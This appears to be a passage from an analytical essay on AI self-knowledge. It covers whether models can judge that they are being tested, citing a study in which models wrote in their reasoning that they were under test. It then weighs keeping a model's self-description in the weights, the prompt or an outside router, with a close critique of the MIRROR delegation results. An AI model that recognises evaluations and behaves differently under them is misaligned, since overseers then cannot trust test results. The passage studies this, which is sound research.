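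Stage judgement has a different problem, because an outsider can do it. Li and colleagues gave some of these questions to engineers, PhD students and high-school students. Stage judgement was the only ability on which the median model did better than people, but people could attempt it because the texts contain clues. For example, a request to summarise an abstract would look like deployment to any reader. A model could therefore classify such texts correctly without applying the answer to itself.

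Separate tests can show that these kinds of knowledge differ, but not that an agent could acquire one without the others. Studying current frontier models can't settle whether it could, because they tend to have several kinds already. For example, in 57% to 84% of test cases in the OpenAI study, the six models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, according to Infobae.

A better experiment would follow the knowledge as it develops. Researchers could train a small model on text with all discussion of AI removed, then teach it its own success rates on many types of task. If the fourth premise and the steps leading to it are right, the model should get better at judging whether it is being tested as its forecasts of its own success improve. If the two kinds of knowledge are separate, its judgments about testing should stay at chance even as its forecasts improve.

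### Weights, prompts and outside programs

Facts that a model learns about itself in training are stored in its weights and are always available, but they can't include anything the developer decides later, such as the model's running speed or permissions. A developer can instead put the self-description in the prompt or in a file, where it takes seconds to update, but then the model has to read it and act on it. The remaining option is for a separate program to hold the description and make the decisions, in which case the model doesn't need access to the description.

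Li and colleagues give a safety reason to keep the self-model outside the weights. They advise developers not to train models specifically for awareness, and think it safer to improve other abilities without giving a model a persistent self-model. If a description of the model stored in another program works as well, developers lose little by following this advice.

Wang compared a description in the prompt with one in an outside program as part of MIRROR, the set of tests that also measured forecasts for combined skills. The comparison used 16 models and 597 tasks, each with two parts that required different skills. Wang had already measured each model's accuracy in MIRROR's eight domains. The models then worked under four conditions:

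| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own scores | 0.600 |
| Its own scores in the prompt | 0.605 |
| Its own scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside router that enforced the scores | 0.143 |

Giving the models their own scores brought no significant improvement. Adding the instruction helped somewhat, and taking the decision away from the models helped far more.

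### What the router's success means

The confident failure rate is the share of task parts in a model's weak domains that the model attempted and got wrong. A domain is weak if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. Despite its name, the rate doesn't use any measure of confidence. A part that the model declines or delegates doesn't count as a failure, even if whoever receives it gets it wrong.

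A router can therefore bring the rate to zero by delegating everything in the weak domains. In another of Wang's comparisons, the router did this, delegating 48% of all the parts. So the fall from 0.600 to 0.143 follows largely from how Wang defined the measure, and doesn't show that the work as a whole improved that much.

The result for the models that only saw their scores is more informative. They had the same information as the router and could have made the same choices. Across the 11 models for which Wang reports these figures, they delegated 15% of parts instead of 10%. The failure rate didn't fall, so the extra delegation apparently prevented few failures in the weak domains. This is the familiar gap between monitoring and control. Most of the 16 models were open models, and newer agents may do better. Only training could show whether the gap is permanent, and Wang cites work in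 which reinforcement learning partly closed a similar one.

Routing also creates a lot of work for others. The share of parts that the 11 models handled themselves fell from 90% to 46%, and they delegated the rest. By Wang's count, 39% of the delegations were unnecessary.

Wang reports that overall success rose from 42.6% to 75.3%, but this assumes that every delegated part comes back correct:

21.0% done correctly by the models + 54.3% delegated = 75.3%

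The models' own contribution had fallen from 32.4% to 21.0%. In a sample of 540 delegated parts, people and tools got only 50.2% right. Wang estimates that help of that quality would raise overall success from 37.3% to 47.5%, which is still a useful gain but a much smaller one. A developer would also have to subtract the cost of the helpers' time, which depends on who they are.

Another comparison seems to favor a record of skills over an internal signal, but it isn't a fair test because it counts only failures in weak domains. When Wang delegated the same share of parts but chose them by the model's confidence, about 32% of the weak-domain parts still failed, compared with none under the router. If a confidence signal correctly picked out a very hard arithmetic problem for a model that is usually good at arithmetic, delegating that problem wouldn't improve the score.

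### Tasks the router has no row for

A router needs to have the type of each task and a measure of how well the model does at that type. Wang's experiment provided both. Every part came with a domain label, and the model had already answered questions from a bank with 625 per domain. Even so, when Wang had another model check the labels of 297 tasks, it flagged 54 for review.

Real jobs don't come with labels, so the coding agent's router has to classify them. If it has one entry for file-handling faults and another for concurrency bugs, it needs a rule for a concurrency bug inside file-handling code. It also needs new scores whenever the developer changes the model or its tools. If the 12-million-character log arrives, a router with a good score for "reading logs" will send it straight to the agent, because the router is in the same position as the record agent.

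The developer could fix this with a program that counts the tokens in each file and compares the total with the context window. Another program could compare a library's release date with the training cutoff. The developer could keep each of the informed agent's five facts outside the model in this way, as long as someone anticipates the comparison a task requires.

When nobody anticipated a task, some system has to work out what the description of M implies for it. That system could be a second language model that reads the description and plans M's work. The planner would need to know that M is a language model with fixed weights and a limited context window, but M wouldn't need to know this. The planner wouldn't need to recognize itself in the description either, because it could treat the description as being about another system.

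This arrangement works best for decisions made before a job starts. Many limits appear only during the work, as when the agent opens a folder at step 140 of a repair and finds a log too large to read. The planner can help only if M reports what it found, and M may not identify the log's size as worth reporting. Having the planner review every step of a 200-step repair would avoid this but add 200 calls to a second model. Putting the size of the context window in M's own instructions may require less computation, and M can use that information as soon as it opens the folder.
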